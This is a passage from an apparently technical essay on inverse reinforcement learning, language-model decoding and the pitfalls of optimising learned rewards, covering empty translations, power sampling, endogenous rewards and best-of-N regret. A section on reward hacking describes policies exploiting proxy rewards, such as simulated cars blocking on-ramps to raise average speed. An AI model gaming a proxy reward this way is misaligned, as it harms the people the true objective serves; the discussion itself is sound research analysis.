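A map can also be partly wrong. Suppose it gives each door a probability p of leading to the correct room and 1 − p of leading to the other. According to this map, choosing b over c raises the chance of reaching room B by 2p − 1. Room B must then be worth 2/(2p − 1) more than room C for the planner to match the expert.

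| Probability the map gives to the right room | Learned reward of B minus that of C | Picks b with this map | Picks b with a corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | None fits | 50% | – |
| 0.25 | −4 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| 0 | −2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

Small errors in the map exaggerate the reward, and larger ones reverse it. The quality of the imitation does not reveal these errors, except at exactly one half.

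The planner's map should match the expert's, even if the expert's map was wrong. If the expert had also mixed up the doors and picked b to reach room C, the planner with the reversed map would have recovered the right reward.

### Learning the map and the cost together

Some systems also learn the world model from the imitation error. In the hall, two solutions then fit the recorded choices perfectly, the correct map with a reward of 2 at room B and the reversed map with a reward of 2 at room C. Swapping the rooms in both the map and the reward leaves the choice of door unchanged, so no number of recorded choices can distinguish the two solutions. Recording where door b leads on a single trip would show which map is correct.

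Amos and colleagues tested how much an imitator can recover from the expert's actions alone. In the first experiment, the expert and learner shared a quadratic cost, and only the linear dynamics were unknown. From eight random starting points, half of the runs recovered the true dynamics and imitated perfectly. The others got stuck in local minima of the imitation error, where they did not imitate the expert well and their learned dynamics were far from the true ones.

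The second experiment used two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. When the learner had to learn both the cost and the dynamics, it recovered the true ones "in many cases", and it imitated much better than a general neural network in nearly every case. But it already had the right equations of motion and only had to find physical quantities such as mass, length and gravity. Its cost was a weighted distance to an unknown goal state. This structure probably ruled out most of the wrong combinations of cost and dynamics that would have fitted the demonstrations, such as the reversed map and reward in the hall.

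In the third experiment, the learner was given the cost, but its equations left out the damping and wind-like force acting on the expert's pendulum, so it could not recover the true dynamics. Amos and colleagues fitted the learner's physical quantities once to the pendulum's observed movements and once to the expert's actions. The first fit predicted the next state slightly better, but the second imitated the expert better. They count this as an advantage of their method because engineers usually want a model to perform a task.

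That is reasonable if the task is imitation, but it makes the learned quantities risky to interpret, because the better imitator had the less accurate map. The errors appeared in the map because the cost was fixed. If the map had been fixed and the cost unknown, they would presumably have appeared in the cost, as in the hall.

In *Differentiable Implicit Layers*, Doneva and colleagues (2020) trained a neural world model on true transitions and used imitation only to learn the cost, a distance to an unknown target state. On a task of swinging a pole upright, their planner's average cost was 13.7, compared with 14.6 for behavioural cloning and 9.2 for the expert. With more varied starting positions, the planner's cost rose to 14.7 and the clone's to 18.4. The planner therefore performed better than the clone from new starting positions, though it remained well short of the expert.

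Comparing actions also causes problems when the demonstrator and the imitator have different bodies, because a heavier robot needs more force to make the same movement. *GAN-MPC* (Burnwal, Santara and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a discriminator to compare the states the two robots passed through, and fitted a separate world model for the imitator. This method matched or beat the alternatives in most simulated tests, but did worse as the bodies became less alike. It also refitted the cost for each new body, so the tests do not show whether one cost would work for all.

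### Horizons and planning steps

A planner's horizon can distort the learned cost even when the map is right. A planner that looks only one step ahead cannot account for the reward in room B, so training must attach a reward of 2 to door b. The result is again the soft Q-function, up to an offset for each state. In general, the shorter the horizon, the more future reward the cost has to include. Amos and colleagues describe earlier work that deliberately added a cost term to make a short-horizon planner act like a long-horizon one, which saved computing time. If such a cost is later used with a longer horizon, the planner may count the same reward twice.

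Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect. Suppose the expert turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees. The planner starts from 0, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the angle with the lowest learned cost. After ten steps it has covered 65% of the distance, so training must put the lowest cost at 15.4 degrees for the planner to output 10. With 40 steps, the same planner turns the wheel by 15.1 degrees, which has a lower learned cost but is further from the expert's angle.

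*Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models* (Mordatch, 2018) shows how training can adapt a score to a short search. The score is an energy that describes a concept, such as moving one object between two others, in a two-dimensional scene of coloured shapes. It is zero when an event fits the concept and positive otherwise. After five demonstrations of a concept, the program produces a matching event in a new scene by taking ten noisy steps down the energy.

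The training objective had two parts. The first gave real events lower energies than generated ones, much as when an energy is fitted without a planner. The second passed an error back through the ten steps so that the steps would end at a low energy. When Mordatch removed the second part, the energy could still distinguish real events from generated and random ones, but ten steps no longer produced events with energies as low as the demonstrations. An energy that ranks events correctly can therefore still guide a short search poorly.

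More planning steps don't always make the results worse. *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that works from images. One network converts an image of the scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts how actions change those numbers. The planner starts with random actions and adjusts them to reduce the distance between the numbers for the predicted final state and those for the goal image. Training compares the resulting actions with the expert's and passes the error back through every planning step into both networks. The networks, and therefore the cost that the planner minimises, are learned by imitation.

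In a test, the planner controlled a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach goals among varying obstacles. With 20,000 demonstrations, increasing the planning steps at test time from 40 to 160 raised the success rate from 38.1% to 64.4%. Doubling the demonstrations while keeping 40 steps gave about the same result, 64.8%. The expert succeeded 73.1% of the time.

Longer optimisation brought the planner closer to the expert's performance here, unlike in the steering example. The random starting plans may help explain this, since they favour a cost that leads different starting points to the same plan. The result is good evidence that the cost was not tuned to exactly 40 steps. But 160 steps is a modest search, and a much larger one might exploit errors in the learned distance.

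### Using a learned distance as a reward

Srinivas and colleagues also used their learned distance with a different optimiser, reinforcement learning. They froze the image network and trained new agents, rewarding them more the closer they were to the goal image. On a difficult version of the reaching task with varying goals, these agents succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 51% for the expert and 48% for the original planner with 160 steps. Agents trained with distances from an image-compression network reached 25%, and those trained with distances from two ordinary imitation networks reached 5% or less.

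This resembles a retraining test, and the learned distance did well on it. The new agents also outperformed the expert at the task itself, so the distance contained more than a record of the expert's actions.

The distance also worked for robots other than those it was learned on. Srinivas and colleagues trained the image network on arms with three and four links, using two arms so that the distance would not overfit the dynamics of one. Each arm had its own world model. They then used the distance to train an arm with five links. In another experiment, they used a distance learned from a simple point-like robot to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk around obstacles. In both experiments, the learned distance worked much better than distances from other networks.

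They then tried a humanoid, which they drew as a point so that the image network could recognise it. The humanoid needed an extra reward for staying on its feet. When they only ended the episode after a fall, it stayed close to the side walls for balance instead of heading for the goal. The demonstrations came from a point robot, which cannot fall over, so they contained no information about how much falling matters.

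A new body greatly changes the robot's dynamics but, unlike the door swap, leaves the same routes open around the obstacles. Srinivas and colleagues also note that the distance to the goal can be seen as a value function. It estimates how far there is still to go, so it already includes part of the route. This makes it easy to optimise, but it could mislead an agent if a familiar passage started to lead somewhere else.

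Mordatch gives a smaller demonstration of reuse. He took the energy for moving between two blue objects and used it as the cost for a simulated robot arm, which a planner controlled through its joint torques. The energy depends on where the objects are, so it still applied when the way of moving them changed. However, he had to specify by hand which objects in the two environments corresponded.

### Rewards trained through a policy update

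The inner optimiser can also be a reinforcement-learning step. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates a policy once on the current reward, measures how far its actions are from the expert's, and differentiates through the update to find how to change the reward so that the next policy is closer to the expert. The policy explores the environment, so the reward has to be useful in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

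Szot and colleagues' first task was to move a point to a goal, with four demonstrated routes. Several maximum-entropy IRL methods learned high rewards along those routes and low rewards everywhere else, which gave little guidance to a new agent starting elsewhere. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that increased towards the goal from every direction. They also tried a harder version with an obstacle. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better. The comparison included AIRL, f-IRL, guided cost learning, and a maximum-entropy method that computes exactly on a grid.

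| Method | No obstacle: original policy | Retrained | Retrained, new starts | Obstacle: original policy | Retrained | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 | – | 1.07 | 0.83 |

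Without the obstacle, BC-IRL passes the retraining test and generalises best to new starts. Some of this advantage is that new agents learn faster with its reward. With three times as much training, agents using AIRL's reward also got within 0.08 of the goal from the new starts. The averages come from only three training runs, and some of the results vary widely between runs.

With the obstacle, BC-IRL's retrained policies ended much further from the goal than the original policy, and from the original starts they did no better than f-IRL's. One possible reason is that, under BC-IRL's training method, once the policy matches the expert, the reward only has to keep it there, and in fixed-length episodes even a constant reward would do that.

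Szot and colleagues also replaced the policy update with a planner that knew the true dynamics. This version learned a good reward without the obstacle but failed when the obstacle was present. They suspect that the planner got stuck in local minima and that differentiating through a long plan is difficult.

BC-IRL's reward transferred well on a simulated robot arm. In the hardest test, with goals spread over a much larger region than in the demonstrations, new policies trained on this reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL's reward. Policies learned directly from the demonstrations by behavioural cloning and GAIL succeeded 35% and 37% of the time, but they were not trained in the new setting. The experiments changed only the starts and goals, so they do not show how the reward would perform under new dynamics.

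### When the cost is a reward

A cost trained through a planner can reasonably be called a reward if the planner's problem is close enough to the expert's. The planner should use the dynamics the expert assumed, look as far ahead as the expert did, and come close to the cost's true minimum. Training the world model on recorded transitions helps match those dynamics if the expert knew the environment well. Even when all these conditions hold, the cost is only one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

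The retraining test is particularly useful here because the new policy learns in the real environment rather than in the planner's model. In the hall, a policy trained on the reversed reward goes through door c, so the test exposes the error without a door swap. An engineer can also improve the planner one part at a time, with a more accurate map, a longer horizon or more steps. If the behaviour gets worse, the cost may have been making up for the fault the engineer removed.

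Keeping the planner out of training avoids this kind of compensation, but doesn't by itself produce a reward. In *Approximate Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Vision-based Imitation Learning*, Lee, Vlahov and colleagues (2021) trained a network to copy an expert's steering and throttle, then took a cost map for driving from its middle layer. A separate planner used the map to avoid areas such as lane boundaries. They report that the map worked better than other learned cost maps in new environments. The map is therefore useful for driving, but the network learned only to predict actions, so this success doesn't establish that the map contains the reward the expert was pursuing.

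## Sampling from a learned objective and maximising it

A system with a learned probability model of an expert's behaviour can *sample* from it, producing each behaviour as often as the model predicts for the expert, or *maximise*, always producing the most probable behaviour. Sampling from an accurate model reproduces the expert's full range of behaviour, including mistakes, whereas maximising produces a single behaviour that the expert may rarely have shown.

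Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. If we sample sequences of 100 tosses, about 97% will contain between 50 and 70 heads, and 100 heads will almost never occur.

Whether 100 heads is a good result depends on why tails occur. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at each of 100 junctions, and heads means taking the quicker one. If the driver takes the slower road only through inattention, 100 heads is a better trip than any on record. But if the driver is delivering parcels and some customers live on the slower roads, 100 heads means those customers don't get their parcels.

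The maximum-entropy model describes the inattentive driver. When the dynamics are deterministic, it gives each whole trip a probability proportional to exp(return/α), so the most probable trip also has the highest return.

### Language models as imitators

Language models are a good test of this assumption. Given any text, they assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes both pretraining on large collections of text and supervised fine-tuning on selected examples as behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the writers of the training text are the experts.

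The dynamics cause no trouble here, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. The free number for each state also cancels when someone compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Under the maximum-entropy model,

total reward of a response = α log p(response | prompt) + a constant for the prompt.

If people wrote according to this model, with quality as their reward, the most probable response would be the best one.

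### The empty translation

Finding the most probable response is hard because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Translation systems of the 2010s used beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the n most probable partial translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Each added token lowers the probability of a text, so their program could discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

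They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a German translation model. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a system "requires just the right amount of beam search errors". The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same pattern with beam search alone, where BLEU peaked at a beam size of n = 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

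The arithmetic is like the coin's. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 70% given the words before it, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%. An empty translation is more probable than that if the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. Sampling would then produce a blank once in a thousand sentences, but maximising would produce one every time. For a 40-word translation, a probability of one in a million is enough to make the blank more probable, which fits the finding that the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

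The models were partly responsible, since a larger one gave the empty translation the highest probability for only 25.8% of sentences. But a perfect model of the training text could have the same problem. A long sentence has thousands of acceptable translations, which divide the probability among them, but only one empty translation. Even if empty translations are rare in the training text, they can therefore be more frequent than any particular good translation.

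If translators followed the maximum-entropy model with quality as the reward, they would produce each good translation more often than a blank one, however many good translations there were. The model could be made to fit by assuming that translators are also rewarded for brevity, since some reward always fits, but the reward would then no longer be quality.

Most of exact search's loss in quality comes from the length of its translations. On the 48% of sentences for which the slower, length-constrained searches finished, exact search scored 37.0 when limited to the lengths that beam search had chosen, the same as beam search. When limited to the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Banning only very short outputs was not enough, because the search then found translations about a third to a half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrected the lengths,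 but exact search still scored only 36.4.

### Sharpened sampling

Sampling from a sharpened distribution falls between ordinary sampling and maximising. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability p of each complete text to a power m and rescale the results to sum to 1. With m = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as m grows it approaches maximising. For the 60/40 coin, m = 4 raises the chance of heads to 84% per toss. A maximum-entropy agent with log p as its reward and a temperature of 1/m produces the same sharpened distribution.

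Sharpening whole texts takes account of what follows each token, whereas the usual practice of low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately. In a variant of Karan and Du's example, a model writes "ab" 44% of the time and "ba" and "bb" 28% each. With m = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with "b" 62% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first letter. Sharpening whole texts with the same m starts with "a" 55% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely text.

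Exact sampling from the sharpened distribution isn't feasible, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model. This generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They used m = 4 and compared the results with those from the same model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The percentages below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

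| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

This is strong evidence that more probable text is sometimes better text, because the gain required no training, answer key or human judgement. About three-quarters of the improvement on MATH500 came from low-temperature sampling and the rest from looking ahead. Responses were also longer, averaging 679 tokens against 600 for ordinary sampling. Karan and Du still don't recommend maximising probability outright. Accuracy was highest at m = 4, though it changed little above m = 2.

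Later work made the method more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports reducing the time per response more than tenfold. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to produce sharpened responses directly. Using 16 candidates had raised the original model's score by 12.4 points, and the trained model achieved 11.6 points of that gain with a single response.

### What happens when the sharpening is more exact

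Talwar, Nemeth and Moss dispute the explanation for these gains in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026). They found that the samplers do not get close to the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation. As m increased, Karan and Du's procedure behaved more and more like a search that accepts a rewrite only if it is more probable. Another method, Power-SMC, extends many drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run with 64 drafts, there were only six distinct beginnings among the final drafts.

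They then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. They also tried a crude alternative that writes 16 drafts at low temperature and replaces them every 64 tokens with copies of the four most probable. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with m = 4.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
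| Low-temperature sampling | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Copying the most probable drafts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned to match the sharpened distribution | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The crude method did about as well as Power-SMC, which suggests the benefit comes from picking probable text rather than from sampling the sharpened distribution accurately. Matching that distribution more closely helped one model but not another. On the base model, which had no instruction training, it produced responses that were far too short. Talwar and colleagues say the approximate samplers avoid this problem because they don't converge. Beam search had kept translation systems from producing empty outputs in the same way seven years earlier.

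### When frequency tracks quality

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a model gets the right answer on 30% of attempts and gives 14 different wrong answers 5% of the time each. Raising these frequencies to the fourth power and rescaling makes the right answer appear 99% of the time. Now suppose a common misconception leads the model to give one of the wrong answers on 40% of attempts. The same calculation reduces the share of right answers from 30% to 24%, and maximising, which always selects the most frequent answer, reduces it to zero.

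Frequency is therefore a good guide when the experts were mostly trying to do the same thing and their errors were scattered, but not when they shared an error or when one option is frequent only because the alternatives can be worded in many ways. Talwar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Sharpening helped most on a model that was already good at the task, and on GPQA the fine-tuned Phi model scored 29.2%, against 29.1% for ordinary sampling.

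With mild sharpening (m = 1.5), the fine-tuned Qwen instruct model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Stronger sharpening lowered that chance because the attempts became too similar.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They prove that the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, are a solution to the offline version of IQ-Learn's problem, so the logits can serve as a soft Q-function. IQ-Learn's subtraction then gives a reward for each token, and over a whole response these rewards add up to the total in the formula above.

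Two theorems describe how good this reward is. Both assume that the training text came from an expert who followed the maximum-entropy model for the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions. The theorems therefore assume a link between frequency and quality, which the empty translations give reason to doubt.

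Let ε be the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context, and let H be the length of the response. The first theorem bounds the error in the predicted preference between two responses by αHε/2. The second bounds the shortfall, under the true reward, of a policy that maximises the endogenous reward. This bound grows as Hε, while the bound for the original model grows as H²ε. Li and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning corrects compounding errors.

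The second theorem compares two upper bounds, which doesn't establish that the new policy is better. The policy in the theorem also has no bonus for randomness, so it always writes the most probable response. For the translation model of 2019, that would often have been an empty translation. This is consistent with the theorem, because ε would be large. If translators leave one sentence in a million blank and the model gives a blank a probability of one in a thousand, ε is at least 6.9. With α = 1 and 20 tokens, the bound in the proof then allows a shortfall of 276, although the highest possible return is 20.

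Li and colleagues used the reward to pick the better of two responses in the RM-Bench benchmark. Its choices were correct 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of four purpose-built reward models (70.1%). Accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 49.4% on the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more polished style. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had also been through preference training, so these scores don't come from demonstrations alone.

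The reward also depended on the instructions. Its accuracy on academic pairs was 76.9% with a prompt describing academic preferences, but 30.4% with a prompt about entertainment. This is useful for an adjustable judge, but it suggests that the model contains many standards of judgement rather than one reward shared by all the people who wrote its training text.

Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The trained model scored 67.4% on MATH500, one of the five. Karan and Du got 69.0% on MATH500 from the same base model with low-temperature sampling alone, though differences in prompts make the comparison rough. Much of the gain may therefore come from sharpening the base model's output distribution.

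The reward in these experiments also differed from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues weighted each token's reward 0.95 times as much as the previous token's, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95% of the weight. With these weights, the soft values no longer cancel over a response, so the arbitrary offset in each state's logits affects the total.

The reward passed a ranking test and improved an existing policy. The improvement does not count as a retraining test, because the learner started from the model that supplied the reward and was penalised for moving away from it.

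*LC-ERD* (2026) claims that logits remove the ambiguity in the reward, leaving a unique reward with the smallest norm. But that reward is unique only because of the preference for a small norm, and the training text provides no evidence for that preference. Removing the ambiguity also would not settle the question of quality, because the ambiguity never affected the ranking of complete responses.

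### Training a language model by IRL

Other methods change the training so that a better reward might result. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite IQ-Learn as ordinary next-token training with an extra penalty. For each token in the demonstrations, the program minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ(log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))²,

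where v is a learned value. The expression in brackets is the implied reward. Setting λ = 0 gives behavioural cloning, and a larger λ ties each token's probability more closely to the change in value that follows it.

On summarising, translation and school mathematics, this improved the quality of responses modestly and their variety more clearly. Wulfmeier and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a generated text's total reward and its task score. For their method it was 0.64 on summaries, 0.43 on translations and 0.17 on mathematics. For rewards extracted from an ordinary imitator it was between −0.05 and 0.04, which is further evidence that imitation alone doesn't produce a measure of quality.

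The higher correlations depended on including some of the model's own outputs in training, which let the reward distinguish those outputs from the demonstrations. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a human reference text, so a high correlation with them mainly shows that the reward is higher for text that resembles the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not report training a new policy on the frozen reward, so their results do not show how such a policy would behave.

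*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to IQ-Learn's reduced objective when later tokens are not discounted, and that, near the solution, the error in the policy's occupancy measure bounds the error in the reward. The method extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. It subtracts a baseline because otherwise every extra token would lower a response's total reward. Across four instruction-following tests, the method improved on supervised fine-tuning for four pretrained models. These results show that the reward is useful for further training, but not whether the improvement comes from recovering a reward or from sharpening.

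### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keep the goal of matching the demonstrations' distribution. A frozen copy of the model turns each text into a list of numbers, its features φ. The program samples several continuations of a prompt and gives each continuation ŷ the reward

2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the model's own continuations),

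where y is the human continuation. The first term rewards resemblance to the human text, and the second penalises resemblance to what the model already writes. Without the second term, the best policy would be to repeat the single continuation with the highest average resemblance, which is maximising again.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that if the features are rich enough, only the true distribution minimises the training loss. They also show that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model would make the solution an energy-based model whose energy is a weighted sum of the features. But their experiments omit that penalty, and the method never computes those weights.

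The reward it does compute, like a discriminator's score, averages zero for every continuation once the model matches the human text, so there is no useful final reward to freeze and test. RARO, a 2025 method that Jelassi and colleagues discuss as related work, does use a discriminator to learn rewards from expert reasoning.

Energy-based fine-tuning worked well for training a policy. The table shows results for a small model trained on programming questions. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the model makes unseen human solutions, so lower is better.

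| Training | Solved with the most probable tokens | Solved at least once in 16 samples | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning on unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Reinforcement learning on unit tests solved more problems but made human solutions much less probable. Energy-based fine-tuning solved slightly more without using any test results, and it made human solutions more probable. It also improved on supervised fine-tuning when the training data was raw code with no tests. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the continuations sampled during training were only eight tokens long.

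## What more search does to a learned objective

The empty translations in the previous section would be a problem even with a perfect model of the training text. Real scores also contain errors, and these matter more when the search is more thorough. A planner keeps the highest-scoring plan it finds, but that plan may be good or its score may be too high.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several projects, and the estimates are right on average. The project with the highest estimate will still tend to be worth less than estimated, because picking the highest estimate favours projects that the analyst overestimated.

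To see how large the effect can be, suppose a planner compares N equally good plans. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner then simply picks the plan with the largest error, M. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all the plans, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2). So exp(tM) averages at most N·exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(t × the average of M) is no larger than that. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

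average of M ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log N)/σ, which gives

average of M ≤ σ√(2 log N).

This limit is 3.03σ for 100 plans and 4.29σ for 10,000. The actual averages are a little lower. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the exact value for 100 plans as 2.51σ, and a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.86σ for 10,000. Comparing a hundred times as many plans therefore adds only about 1.35σ to the overestimate.

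If the plans differ in quality, a high score partly reflects a better plan. Suppose the true values also follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ as the errors. The best of 100 scores is then about 3.55σ above the mean. More search still finds better plans in this case, but their true values are on average only half as far above the mean as their scores. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports corrected simulations in which the disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

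Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. In this example, the correction halves each score's distance from the average. This makes the forecast accurate, but the planner still picks the same plan because the ranking doesn't change. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others.

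### Errors away from the demonstrations

A learned objective's scores are usually less reliable for plans that differ greatly from the recorded behaviour it was trained on, because those scores depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. A learned world model has the same weakness.

Suppose a route planner estimates travel times. Routes on recorded streets take 30 minutes, and the planner's estimates for them have a standard error of 1 minute. Routes on unrecorded streets take 35 minutes, with a standard error of 4 minutes. If the planner compares one route of each kind, it picks the slower one 11% of the time. The table shows the average lowest estimate for each kind as the planner compares more routes.

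| Routes compared of each kind | Lowest estimate, recorded streets | Lowest estimate, unrecorded streets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 minutes | 35.0 minutes |
| 100 | 27.5 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 10,000 | 26.1 minutes | 19.6 minutes |

With 100 routes of each kind, the planner usually picks an unrecorded route, and with 10,000 it almost always does. As it searches more routes, the predicted trip gets shorter but the actual trip gets longer. This happens only if the errors are larger for the worse routes. If all the estimates were equally reliable, more search would not make the chosen route worse on average.

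Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define *reward hacking* in a way that fits this case. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true aim is to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for this in ordinary traffic. But the policy that maximised it made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway drove fast while the others waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

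### Why a low average error is not enough

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for the simplest kind of search. A base policy proposes N answers to a prompt, a learned reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the base policy's answers are worth 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1 in 1,000 is worth nothing, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The average squared error is only 0.001. If the system samples ten candidates and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a worthless answer 1% of the time. With 100 candidates this rises to 9.5%, with 1,000 to 63%, and with 10,000 to more than 99.9%.

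The general result concerns *regret*, the amount by which the system's average true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers, and let R be the range of possible rewards. The coverage coefficient C measures how much more often the comparison policy gives its typical answers than the base policy does. Once N is large enough for the base policy to have a good chance of proposing such answers, the regret is at most a constant times

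R·C·log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, which lowers the first term, and a badly overrated one, which raises the second. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term sometimes reflects actual regret. For any small ε and almost any N, there is a problem with good coverage in which the regret is at least about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. A low average error on the base policy's answers therefore doesn't guarantee low regret after a search.

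This is a worst-case result, so more search may be harmless in a particular problem. It also assumes that the reward model stays fixed and that the system makes a single choice. The engineer could try to stop at the best N, but the best N depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown. Even the best N can only guarantee a regret of order ε^(2/3), while a better method can achieve order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring the other factors.

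Their better method penalises the chosen policy for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is β times the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The resulting policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by

(score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example above, setting β = 0.1 gives the worthless answer a probability of 0.2%, and setting β = 0.01 gives it 1.1%. These probabilities stay the same however many candidates the program samples, because extra samples only help it follow this policy more accurately.

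Language-model training usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which makes the multiplier grow exponentially with the score. At β = 0.01, the worthless answer would get 96% of the probability. The two values of β are not strictly comparable, but the example shows how much more weight a KL penalty can give to a small difference in scores.

In experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy with the ordinary method rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with the χ² penalty was essentially stable. However, the guarantee is only a minimum level of performance, and its quality still depends on choosing β well.

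### Plans never tried and plans misjudged

A planner may fail because of its search rather than its score. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *search failures* from *scoring failures*. In a search failure, a successful plan would have scored higher than the chosen one, but the planner never tried it. In a scoring failure, a plan that fails scores at least as high as a successful one.

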